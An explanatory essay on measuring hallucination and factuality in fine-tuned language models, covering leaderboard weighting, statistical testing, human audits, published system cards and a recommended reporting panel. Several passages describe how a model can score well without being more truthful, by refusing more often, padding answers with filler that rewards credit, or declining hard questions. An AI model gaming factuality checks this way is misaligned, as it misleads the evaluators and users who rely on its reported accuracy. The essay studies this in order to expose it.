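A gate disqualifies an answer that fails a minimum requirement, whatever its other merits. The FACTS test for long answers about a supplied document works this way. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support. They also decide whether the answer properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell. The reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" agrees with the document but gives no reasons,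 so it fails.

The gate stops a model from scoring well with refusals and single safe facts, and nobody has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against precision. But an answer that barely passes gets the same score as a far more detailed one, and a refusal gets the same score as an invented answer. Combining judgements doesn't remove their errors either. When Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts on support with human ratings of 320 answers, the F1 scores for detecting unsupported answers were only 46% and 50%.

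### When the weights matter

The overall FACTS Score is the plain average of accuracy on the four tests. Besides documents and images, these cover short questions answered from memory and harder questions answered with web search. The results for four models from 2025 were:

| Model | FACTS Score | Documents | Images | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
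| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Gemini 3 Pro beats Grok 4 on all four tests, so it has a higher combined score with any positive weights. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the model trained with GRPO dominates both the base model and the DPO version on precision, supported claims and win rate, although it leads the DPO version in precision by only 0.3 points.

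Among the five models with the highest FACTS Scores, one model dominates the other in only two of the ten pairs, and adding more measures makes dominance less likely. Gemini 3 Pro fails to dominate GPT-5 only because it is 0.6 points behind on documents, well within the margin of error of about 2 points. A dominance rule therefore needs some tolerance for noise.

When neither of two models leads on every test, their order can depend on how the scores are combined. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5 on three tests, and GPT-5 leads on search. With equal weights Gemini is 0.3 points ahead, but GPT-5 takes the lead if the weight on search rises from 25% to just over 26%. GPT-5 also leads, by 63.7 to 63.3, if the memory and search tests are scored by the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions, which Cheng and colleagues report as a secondary metric. The gap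 is also smaller than the margin of error, so the leaderboard's order for this pair means very little.

An average can also rise while something important gets worse. Gemini 3 Pro's score is 6.7 points higher than its predecessor's, but its accuracy on documents is 5.2 points lower. A company that only wants summaries of its own files should probably prefer the older model. Cheng and colleagues say that analysing the tests separately gives "the most complete insight", and that the average is meant to make comparison easier.

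Some trade-offs are made within the components of a combined score, so changing the weights doesn't alter them. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each answered about 16% of the memory questions correctly, so this test adds the same amount to both scores. But GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the questions and got roughly 16% wrong, while Grok 4 Fast got about 70% wrong. Accuracy over all questions sets the penalty $\lambda$ for a wrong answer to zero, so the average doesn't penalize wrong answers on this test either.

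A combined score that is computed for each answer and then averaged can even contradict dominance, ranking a model lower although its average precision and recall are both higher. On biographies, the base model in the benchmark of Amatya and colleagues had slightly higher average precision than FactGRPO (0.351 against 0.342) and slightly higher average recall (0.472 against 0.466), but FactGRPO had the higher F1@20 (0.383 against 0.370). None of these differences is significant, but such a reversal can occur without any error in the calculation. Suppose one model writes two answers, the first with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and the second with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1. Both averages are 0.6, but each answer has an F1 of only 0.33. A second model that scores 0.5 on both measures for every answer has lower averages but an F1 of 0.5. F1 is a harmonic mean, so it favours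 answers whose precision and recall are similar, and the averages don't show how many answers are like that.

### Trade-off curves

Evaluators can postpone the choice of weights by plotting the length of a model's answers at each level of factuality. Many models can give a short, careful answer or a long, riskier one, so a curve describes them better than a single point. If the fine-tuned model's curve lies above the base model's everywhere, the fine-tuned model is better for any user who values both length and factuality. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the level of factuality the user needs.

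Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained Mistral-7B to follow a requested level of accuracy, such as 90% of claims correct. To make training examples, they split biographies written by the model into claims and asked it how likely each claim was to be true. They then removed the least likely claims until the rest met the target, which produced up to ten versions of each biography, from nearly unedited to very strictly filtered.

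The table shows the share of test biographies that met each target:

| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Target in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Target in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Stating the target without training made no useful difference. Training helped most at the strictest level, but more than three quarters of the biographies still missed the target. At 80%, the improvement was about five of the 183 test biographies, which could be due to chance.

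Gong and colleagues also plot factuality against informativeness and report that the trained model's curve "generally dominates" the others, though the gap to the prompted model is small. They measure informativeness by the number of claims, whether correct or not. This doesn't matter when comparing two models at the same factuality, because the one with more claims also has more correct ones. But along a single curve, longer answers can look more informative even when the additional claims are mostly false. Counting only supported claims would avoid this.

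The previous section's comparison with the base model's most confident answers can also be made claim by claim. In the first section's example, 6 of the fine-tuned model's 8 claims are supported. If 7 of the base model's 8 most confident claims are supported, deleting its other 12 claims works better than the fine-tuning did. Repeating this for other numbers of claims gives the base model's whole curve.

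### Can a panel be gamed too?

A panel can also mislead. A developer can leave out the measure that got worse, or report a lower unsupported-claim rate and a higher precision as if they were separate improvements. A developer can also train a model to target every measure in the panel at once.

A combined score has the same weakness, though, because someone has to choose its formula. A developer who sees the results first can pick $K = 10$ to favour X or $K = 20$ to favour Y, and readers who see only the final score can't tell. Fixing the measures in advance and reporting all of them prevents selective reporting in either case. A panel reported this way keeps the information that a single score discards, and it can still produce a ranking if one measure is named as primary before the test.

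A fixed panel is also harder to game than a single score, because a useless or padded answer has to do well on every measure. In the ablation by Chen and colleagues, one model was trained with a reward for precision and detail. Its average precision and claim count suggest an F1@20 of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the version trained with precision and the judge, and 0.62 for the base model. F1@K would therefore select the model with the worst win rate in the ablation, a problem that a panel including the win rate would reveal.

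A combined score is still defensible as a summary if it is published with its weights and components, and if the ranking holds for any weights a reasonable user might choose. The FACTS Leaderboard meets the first two conditions, but meets the third only for some pairs of models. Gemini 3 Pro stays ahead of GPT-5 until the documents test makes up about 94% of the score, with the other tests sharing the rest equally, so few users would dispute that order. Adding just over one percentage point to the weight on search reverses the order of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, so the leaderboard would do better to report a tie between them.

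## How should a base model and its fine-tuned version be compared?

In a fair comparison, only the model's weights differ. Both models answer the same prompts with the same decoding settings (the rules for turning the model's word probabilities into text), and all the answers are scored with the same verifier, evidence source and judge. Amatya and colleagues built their common benchmark this way and included the base model as a row in every table.

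### What to hold fixed

Amatya and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and capped long answers at 1,024 tokens. A cap can bias the comparison if it cuts off the base model's answers but not the fine-tuned model's shorter ones. When scoring failed for a prompt, they left it out for every model so that all the averages covered the same prompts.

Both models' answers should also be scored in the same session, because search results and commercial judges change over time. Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice on 64 prompts, and the two F1@100 scores differed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 5.0. Their first estimate of FactAlign's gain, 2.7 points, was within this noise. When they then scored FactAlign and its base model together on 190 prompts, the gain was again 2.7 points, but the interval was 1.3 to 4.2, so the gain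 was probably real.

Copying the base model's score from an earlier paper is riskier. When Amatya and colleagues used a newer version of the LongFact questions, the score for the same weights changed by about 19 points.

### Prompts and comparison rows

The prompts should include new questions from the training domain and questions from outside it. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. Their method modifies DPO by swapping the answers in a training pair when the preferred one is hallucinated and the other is factual. It also trains the model more strongly to prefer the factual answer when only one of the two is factual.

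After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4% on held-out questions from the same collection as the training data. On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, it rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. The increase is only about ten answers, so it could be chance, and the base model had little room to improve. But the other models also improved less reliably outside the training domain. Of the seven models tested, six had a lower rate on the held-out questions and four had a lower rate on AlpacaEval.

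A developer can learn more by adding other systems to the comparison:

| Row | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Base model | The total effect of the training |
| Base model, asked to be brief or careful | Whether a prompt would have worked as well |
| Base model, answering only when confident | Whether the training beats a confidence threshold |
| Model after the supervised stage | What the later stage added |
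| Model trained on similar text without the factuality filter | Whether the filter mattered |
| Trivial baselines from the earlier section | What the metrics fail to penalise |

The row for the supervised stage changed how Amatya and colleagues interpreted their results. Reinforcement learning, the later stage, changed long-form precision and F1@K by less than three points for every method, and none of these changes was significant. Without that row, a reader might have credited reinforcement learning with changes that happened before it began.

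### Instruments that fail independently

Two measures support each other only if the same mistake is unlikely to affect both. Chaduvula and colleagues report a factuality score, a hallucination rate and a win rate, but they compute all three from the 0-to-10 score that GPT-4o-mini gives each answer without seeing any evidence. The factuality score is the average, the hallucination rate is the share of answers that score below 5, and the win rate is the share of prompts, excluding ties, on which the fine-tuned model scores higher.

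Suppose two models are equally accurate, but GPT-4o-mini scores each of the fine-tuned model's answers one point too high because of their tone. This one error would look like three improvements: the average rises by a point, answers that deserved a 4 get a 5 and no longer count as hallucinated, and many ties become wins.

The published examples suggest that this judge makes such mistakes. One prompt requested a guide to bypassing a government agency's encryption. The model trained with standard DPO complied and scored 1 for factuality, partly because GPT-4o-mini judged the answer illegal and unethical. The other model refused and scored 9. If refusals earn high factuality scores, a model can improve all three measures by refusing more often.

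GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data, and Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and the trained model may fail in the same ways. However, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.8 on a sample. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions provide stronger evidence because they are scored against an answer key. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on these questions rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

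A better set of instruments would have different weaknesses:

| Instrument | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| Verifier with web evidence | Rejects true claims about obscure subjects |
| Pairwise judge without evidence | Prefers long or confident answers |
| Short questions with an answer key | Misses errors that appear only in long answers |
| Human audit | Leaves wide margins of error because the sample is small |

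Using judges from several model families also helps. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) studied how to teach a model new facts without damaging its other abilities. It used judges from the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families, and counted an answer as correct only if at least two judges found all the core facts in it.

The judges failed more often for some training methods than for others. On one set of technical questions, they returned 50 invalid votes out of 3,366 for the models trained with InstructReplay and 518 for those trained with a rival method. This left 30 questions without a majority verdict for InstructReplay and 128 for the rival. Since Shi and colleagues counted unresolved questions as not learned, part of the difference in scores may come from the judges. A developer should check how often each instrument fails on each model.

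Regrading the same answers with a different judge shows how much a result depends on the judge. When Amatya and colleagues did this for TruthfulQA, up to a third of the labels changed. The large losses of FactGRPO and FAITH remained, so they don't depend on one judge's standards.

### Why the reward model should not be the evaluator

If a reward model is also used to evaluate the result, its errors will probably show up as improvements. This is one reason the insurance model's low HHEM rate was weak evidence.

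Suppose the true precision of a model's answers to a question has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the reward model's measurement error is independent of true precision and has the same standard deviation. If both are normally distributed, answers that the reward model scores 20 points above average are only 10 points better on average, and the other 10 points are measurement error. An evaluator with unrelated errors would therefore measure a gain of about 10 points instead of 20.

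Using a different language model inside the same metric removes only some of the errors that the training reward and the evaluation share. For example, FactGRPO's reward and VeriScore both give credit for filler, so VeriScore can't show whether the fine-tuned model learned to add it.

Picking the best checkpoint has the same effect on a smaller scale, so the final test needs prompts that weren't used to pick it. Shi and colleagues chose the strength of their method using two of their six combinations of model and domain, and they describe the other four as the fairer test.

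### Comparing answers of the same length

Precision can rise simply because answers get shorter. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For subjects other than people, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

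In GPT-4o's biographies, 9.5% of claims were unsupported at about 500 words and 5.5% at 100. If fine-tuning did nothing but shorten the model's answers by this much, a developer could report a 42% reduction in hallucination. The effect may be larger or smaller in other models.

Zhao and colleagues also tested why longer answers are less precise. They made the first sentence of each biography false and let the model continue. Precision after that sentence was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% when the opening was unchanged, so early errors didn't cause later ones. They attribute the decline to the model generating its most reliable facts first and then having only less certain details left. Consistent with this, precision fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several.

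Length-controlled win rates adjust only the judge's verdicts for length, so precision has to be compared separately at equal length. There are several ways to do this, each with a drawback.

The simplest way to compare the two models at equal length is to ask both for answers at the same set of lengths, as Zhao and colleagues did with one model. With 500 prompts, two models and five lengths, the developer has to score 5,000 answers. At the costs per answer that Zhao and colleagues report, scoring them would cost about $335 with their own evaluator, which checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, and about $2,500 with SAFE. The fine-tuned model may ignore the requested length, so the developer has to measure the actual length of the answers.

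Another option is to use the normal answers but keep only prompts on which the two models wrote similar amounts. This requires no new answers, but if fine-tuning made most answers much shorter, few prompts will remain. Those prompts may also be unusual, such as questions about people about whom the base model wrote little.

Cutting the longer answer to the length of the shorter one keeps every prompt in the comparison, but it favours the longer answer because it compares the most reliable part of that answer with the whole of the other. In biographies written by GPT-4o, for example, the first sentence had a precision of 97.1%, compared with 90.8% for the rest.

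Whichever method the developer uses, it is better to match the number of claims than the number of words, since one can rise while the other falls, as happened with FactAlign. Comparing normal answers still matters, because those are what users will read. If the fine-tuned model is more precise only in its normal answers, asking the base model to be brief would probably have worked just as well.

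### Testing whether a difference is real

For claim rates, Amatya and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until they had a sample as large as the original set, then calculated the difference between the two models' rates on that sample. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the differences as a confidence interval. Because both models are scored on the same sample each time, a sample with many hard prompts affects both.

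The interval for FactAlign's gain implies that the differences on individual prompts had a standard deviation of about 10 points. As a rough guide, a comparison with that much variation needs about 200 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain, and about 800 for the same chance of detecting a 1-point gain.

For questions graded as correct or incorrect, Amatya and colleagues used McNemar's exact test, which considers only the questions on which the two models' grades differ. If the models are equally good, each should be correct on about half of these. Between FactGRPO's supervised stage and its final model, 38 TruthfulQA answers changed from incorrect to correct and 42 changed the other way. A split at least this uneven would occur about 74% of the time by chance, so there is no evidence that accuracy changed.

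The same gain in accuracy can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers changed. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions rises from 40% to 43%. If 50 answers became correct and 20 became incorrect, the p-value is below 0.001. If 280 became correct and 250 became incorrect, it is about 0.2. When models can also decline to answer, one test should compare correct answers with everything else, and another should compare incorrect answers with everything else. A model that only declines more often will then show fewer incorrect answers but no more correct ones.

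To allow for the number of metrics, Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a different threshold. With five metrics, the first threshold is 0.05/5, the next is 0.05/4, and so on. Testing stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here is an invented example:

| Metric | p-value | Threshold | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported-claim rate | 0.004 | 0.0100 | yes |
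| Abstention rate | 0.011 | 0.0125 | yes |
| Detail level | 0.020 | 0.0167 | no |
| Win rate | 0.030 | 0.0250 | no |
| Factual error rate | 0.400 | 0.0500 | no |

Without the correction, four of the five results would count as significant.

A developer can avoid some of this loss by naming a primary metric before seeing any results. The developer tests that metric alone at the usual 5% level and tests the others, with Holm's correction, only if the first result is significant. If the goal is to reduce false statements, the factual error rate is the natural choice, as long as the verifier can reliably find contradictions. If it can't, the developer can use the unsupported-claim rate and have people check how many of the unsupported claims are false.

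A loss that isn't statistically significant may still be too large to accept. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the detail level by 1 claim, with a confidence interval from a loss of 3 to a gain of 1. If the developer decided in advance to accept a loss of at most 2 claims, the model fails, because the data don't rule out a loss of 3.

None of these tests accounts for variation between training runs. If three runs with different random seeds improve precision by 2, 5 and 8 points, the average gain is 5 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.5 to 12.5. Six runs with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to about 1.9 to 8.1.

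Chaduvula and colleagues repeated training with three seeds, but only for their smallest model. Its hallucination rate was 29.2% with their method and 41.3% with standard DPO. The standard errors were below one percentage point, so the difference is much larger than the variation between runs. Shi and colleagues ran InstructReplay and two competing methods three times each, and InstructReplay did better in 35 of 36 comparisons between runs.

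### Claims in the same answer are not independent

A test on 500 answers with 25 claims each produces 12,500 labels, but it provides much less information than 12,500 independent claims would. If a model knows little about a person, many claims in that biography will be wrong together. With $n$ claims in total, $m$ claims per answer and a correlation of $\rho$ between claims in the same answer, the effective number of independent claims is

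$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the denominator is $1 + 24 \times 0.1 = 3.4$, so the 12,500 claims give the same precision as about 3,700 independent claims. For an unsupported-claim rate of 40%, the margin of error is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if all 12,500 claims were independent.

Adding prompts helps much more than lengthening answers. Both double the number of claims to verify, but doubling the claims per answer to 50 raises the effective number of claims only to about 4,200, while doubling the number of prompts raises it to about 7,400.

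The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the real value may be higher. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims and almost none between claims further apart. But they measured errors relative to each answer's average, which leaves out the differences between easy and hard subjects. Suppose half the biographies describe famous people, with 80% of claims supported, and half describe obscure people, with 20% supported. Even if claims within each biography are otherwise independent, the correlation $\rho$ is 0.36, and the 12,500 claims carry only as much information as about 1,300 independent claims.

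The paired bootstrap accounts for this automatically, as long as it draws whole prompts and not individual claims. If several prompts come from the same source, it should draw whole sources. Shi and colleagues drew whole articles for their 512 biomedical questions, which came from 440 articles.

### Auditing a sample by hand

People need to check claims from both models, and many more than in the audit of VeriScore. If 65% of a verifier's rejections are correct for one model and 80% for the other, a developer needs to check about 135 rejected claims from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Drawing at most one claim from each answer largely avoids the problem of correlated claims.

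The annotators shouldn't know which model wrote a claim or how the verifier labelled it. They need separate labels for claims that are supported, contradicted or unconfirmed, and for text that isn't a checkable claim. They should also be free to search beyond the verifier's results, or they will miss the same evidence it missed. Zhao and colleagues let three annotators search the whole internet and took the majority verdict on each of 786 claims. The paper's own evaluator agreed with that verdict on 89% of claims, SAFE on 84% and FActScore on 70%.

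An audit like this can also estimate the factual error rate when the verifier only separates supported from unsupported claims. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the unsupported-claim rate from 40% to 25%, and annotators find that 50 of the base model's 135 rejected claims are false, compared with 95 of the fine-tuned model's 135. If the verifier accepts hardly any false claims, the factual error rate rises from about 15% to 18%. With this many claims, each estimate has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so the audit would not establish which model makes more false claims.

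Two people should label every claim independently, after a pilot round to find unclear instructions. Their raw agreement can mislead because they would sometimes agree by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. If they agree on 78% of claims and would agree on 56% by chance, kappa is $(0.78 - 0.56)/(1 - 0.56) = 0.5$. They should also read some complete answers, because claims the extractor missed won't appear in a sample of extracted claims.

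Many published evaluations leave out the details needed to judge their quality. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from papers published between 2019 and 2024. They looked for ten pieces of information, and only 8 evaluations reported all of them. The most common omissions were:

| Missing information | Evaluations, out of 64 |
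|---|---|
| How the researchers ensured quality | 41 |
| What they paid the annotators | 37 |
| What the annotation screen looked like | 34 |
| Agreement between annotators | 27 (20 in the paper's chart) |
| Instructions to annotators | 18 |
| Who the annotators were | 14 |

Five evaluations didn't define hallucination. Among those that reported agreement, Schmidtová and colleagues classified it as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in 2. They suspect that some researchers don't report low agreement because reviewers might reject the paper. But low agreement can also mean that the claims are hard to judge, which readers need to know.

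Only seven of the papers compared answers with outside knowledge. Most of the others checked whether a text agreed with its source, which usually takes less searching. A developer who audits open-ended answers therefore has few published examples to follow, and may need more time per claim than the literature suggests.

### Checking for side effects

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that no hallucination metric measures. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on short answers containing new facts. With standard fine-tuning, SmolLM3-3B's accuracy on the new biomedical questions rose by 21 percentage points. But its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, fell from 71% to 9%. One prompt asked for a letter in lowercase encouraging a friend to vote. The base model wrote 155 words, while the fine-tuned model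 replied with one sentence that began with a capital letter.

Checkpoints that gave shorter answers tended to lose more points. Across 60 fine-tuned checkpoints, the rank correlation between relative answer length and the change in score was 0.77 on IFEval, 0.81 on a set of maths problems and 0.84 on a set of reasoning tasks. These correlations don't show that shorter answers caused the losses. One variant lost 4.3 points on the maths problems even though its answers stayed as long as the base model's, and IFEval scores fell much more on instructions about structure and content than on instructions about length.

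Multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of damage. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Shi and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the answer options, so the models didn't have to write anything. After standard fine-tuning, the average score fell by 0.4 points on MMLU, compared with 35 points on the four benchmarks that required written answers.

Some of that loss came from formatting. On the reasoning tasks, the scoring program couldn't extract an answer from 45% of replies, up from 6%. A developer should report this share separately, because a model that gives the right answer in the wrong format needs a different fix from one that can no longer solve the problem.

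These models learned new facts, so training aimed at reducing hallucination may do less harm. But it can shorten answers just as much, as FAITH's three-word biographies show. The damage also seems avoidable. In InstructReplay, the base model answers 9,600 general instructions, and training then keeps the fine-tuned model's word probabilities close to the base model's on those answers. This reduced the average drop in score on the five benchmarks from 28.1 to 2.4 points, and the models learned about as many new facts as with standard fine-tuning.

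## What should a report contain?

Min and colleagues recommend reporting abstentions and claim counts alongside FActScore. For example, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision on biographies, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per answer to ChatGPT's 37 and declined 12% of requests to ChatGPT's 16%.

Claim counts still don't measure what a text leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England whose claims are accurate. It describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but never explains how she became queen.

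In 2026, Amatya and colleagues added relevance to the list. They ask researchers to report relevance-aware scores together with claim counts and abstention rates, and to release code that matches the published paper. They had contacted the researchers behind all five methods about mismatches between the papers and the released material, but only one group had replied by the time Amatya's team wrote up its results.

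### What developers publish now

A system card is a developer's account of a new model's tests and risks. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. It reports how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. The second measure is a useful addition because longer answers don't automatically do worse on it. But the section's text doesn't include claim counts, the abstention rate or answer length, and a model could improve on both measures by declining to answer more questions. Outsiders can't rerun the test because the conversations come from private users.

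Earlier OpenAI cards also gave a rate per claim. According to Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its answers had at least one major error. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), a news article about an earlier launch, confuses the two kinds of rate. It reports that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, then concludes that roughly one in ten responses could contain hallucinations. At that error rate, if errors were independent, about 64% of answers with ten claims would contain at least one incorrect claim.

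Astra's headline hallucination rate also changed after publication, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI's launch post first gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A later version gave 2% and 9.4%, and OpenAI then restored the original figures. Astra's rate was therefore 66% or 79% lower than Sol's, depending on the version of the post. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and settings. That variation is as large as a 4% rate itself, so the figure needs an uncertainty interval. Two Stanford researchers told her that the system card doesn't give the number of test items, which readers would need to estimate that interval.

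OpenAI reports results on health questions much better, giving each model's length-adjusted score, unadjusted score and average answer length. On HealthBench, GPT-5.5 has a higher unadjusted score than Astra (58.4 against 56.9), but its answers are about a third longer, and after the adjustment Astra leads 58.3 to 56.5. Because OpenAI gives both scores, readers can see that the adjustment changes which model ranks first. When OpenAI found that a misconfiguration had affected Astra's health scores, it corrected them and recorded the correction in a dated change log.

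Anthropic takes refusals into account when it tests models on factual questions without search. In September 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Mythos 5.1's net accuracy was slightly lower, so the net score must penalise errors. Accuracy over all questions would have shown only an improvement. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Mythos Preview, lists a separate test for input hallucinations, such as inventing the contents of a file.

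Google's FACTS Leaderboard, discussed earlier, grades whole answers, so readers can't tell how many false claims an inaccurate answer contains.

Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector, runs a leaderboard for summaries. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, and the detector scores each summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The leaderboard also lists the answer rate (one minus the abstention rate), the average summary length, and the factual consistency rate, which is just 100% minus the hallucination rate.

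The answer rate matters because the hallucination rate leaves out articles that a model declined to summarise. In an August 2025 copy of the older leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, Kimi-K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% but had summarised only 89.5% of the articles. If it had summarised the rest and hallucinated on all of them, its rate would have been 11.5%. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models on the newer test leaves out those with answer rates below 95%, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it. A model that would hallucinate on 8% of all articles could still have a reported rate of 3.2% if it declined 5% of them and would have hallucinated on every one it declined.

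None of Vectara's columns measures how much of the article a summary covers. A program that copied the first sentence of every article should get a hallucination rate near 0% and an answer rate of 100%, and only the length of its summaries would look unusual.

Outsiders can't check the rates either, because the articles aren't public. DEV.co notes that the open version of the detector may perform differently from the one behind the leaderboard. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's own researchers, reports that detectors and language-model judges still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. Keeping the articles private prevents developers from training on them. Publishing a few hundred articles with their summaries and scores, then retiring those articles from the test, would let people check the detector while the remaining articles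 stay private.

| | What it counts | Refusals | Amount of information | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Answers with any error, answers that repeat a flagged error | no | no | no |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Correct and incorrect answers, net accuracy | yes | not needed for short answers | not needed for short answers |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Summaries that the detector flags | yes | no | yes |

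### A minimum panel

For open-ended questions, a report needs at least seven measures. Each one catches a failure that the others can miss, and some are unnecessary for simpler tasks:

| Measure | Failure it catches | Short questions with an answer key | Summaries of a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported-claim rate | The model states things without backing | drop | keep, with the document as evidence |
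| Factual error rate | Only unconfirmed claims disappeared, while false ones stayed | keep, as the share of incorrect answers | drop if the summary only has to match the document |
| Supported claims per answer | The model became precise by saying little | drop | replace with coverage of the main points |
| Relevance: share of supported claims that help to answer the question | True filler | drop | drop if coverage is measured |
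| Abstention rate | The model avoids hard questions | keep | keep |
| Win rate | Vague, repetitive or badly organised answers | drop | keep |
| Answer length | A change in length explains the other changes | drop | keep |

The unsupported-claim rate and the factual error rate aren't interchangeable. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI and found that Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13. For another 7, the annotators had inferred that the claim was false because Wikipedia would probably have mentioned it if it were true. The rest were mostly subjective statements and annotators' mistakes. If the budget doesn't allow an audit, the developer should leave the factual error rate blank and not call the unsupported-claim rate a rate of false statements.

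For short questions, a report needs only the counts of correct, incorrect and declined answers, since readers can calculate every rate they need from them. This holds only if the model replies with just the answer, because an added explanation can contain errors that the answer key doesn't cover.

A developer whose model writes summaries can leave out a separate measure of truth only if users don't also rely on the model's own knowledge. *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic questions, reports factual errors and faithfulness errors separately. Claude Sonnet did well on factual errors but had a higher rate of faithfulness errors than GPT-5 or Claude Opus.

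Reports on summaries and other document tasks should also give the number of errors in each faulty answer. In a small test, *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 40% of Gemini's 10 answers about supplied documents and 40% of ChatGPT's 15. Gemini's faulty answers averaged 4 hallucinations each, while ChatGPT's averaged 1.5. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* goes further and reports how many answers had no unsupported claims, how many had one, and so on. Most faulty answers had only one, but a system built on GPT-5 produced one answer with eight and another with nine. A lawyer would want to know about those two answers, which an average would hide.

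A report should also give separate results for easy and hard subjects. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so an overall average depends heavily on who is in the test set.

### Why a headline needs a breakdown

The panel describes one system at a time, but a headline figure can combine several. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, report that their version of Gemma-3-12B is 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. While the model answers, probes on its activations flag claims that are probably false. In a separate context, the model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and the system inserts the result into the answer before the model continues. Other probes supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, which trained the model to write better retractions and corrections.

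The 58% has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less by itself | 10 |
| Inserted corrections lead to fewer hallucinations in the answer | 35 |
| Corrections resolve hallucinations that the model has already written | 13 |

The fine-tuned weights alone give the 10% reduction, and a developer who copies only the training should expect about that much. The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, hallucinated roughly 31% less, so about half of the headline figure doesn't depend on fine-tuning the model. This doesn't make the full system less useful.

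Prasad and colleagues also checked for side effects. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, and Gemini preferred its answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. Both checks belong in a panel, but these results are for answers without inserted corrections, where hallucination fell by only 10%. With the corrections, the number of claims fell to 59.1, and repeated corrections occasionally made the text degenerate. The preference test didn't include these answers. A developer should therefore run the whole panel on the configuration that produced the headline result.

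Prasad and colleagues used the same kind of pipeline, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, to label the probes' training data and to produce the final results. They acknowledge this overlap and checked labels by hand. They also put the full graded answers online, so readers can look for errors the grader missed.

### A sample table

An invented example shows what a complete comparison could look like. A base model and its fine-tuned version answer 500 open-ended questions, and annotators check 135 unsupported claims from each. Per-answer averages exclude declined questions. The last two columns show trivial baselines.

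| Measure | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Change (95% interval) | Always refuses | 20 obvious truths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported-claim rate | 40% | 28% | −12 points (−14 to −10) | – | 0% |
| Factual error rate (from the audit) | 14% | 13% | −1 point (−5 to +3) | – | 0% |
| Supported claims per answer | 14.4 | 13.0 | −1.4 (−2.1 to −0.7) | – | 20 |
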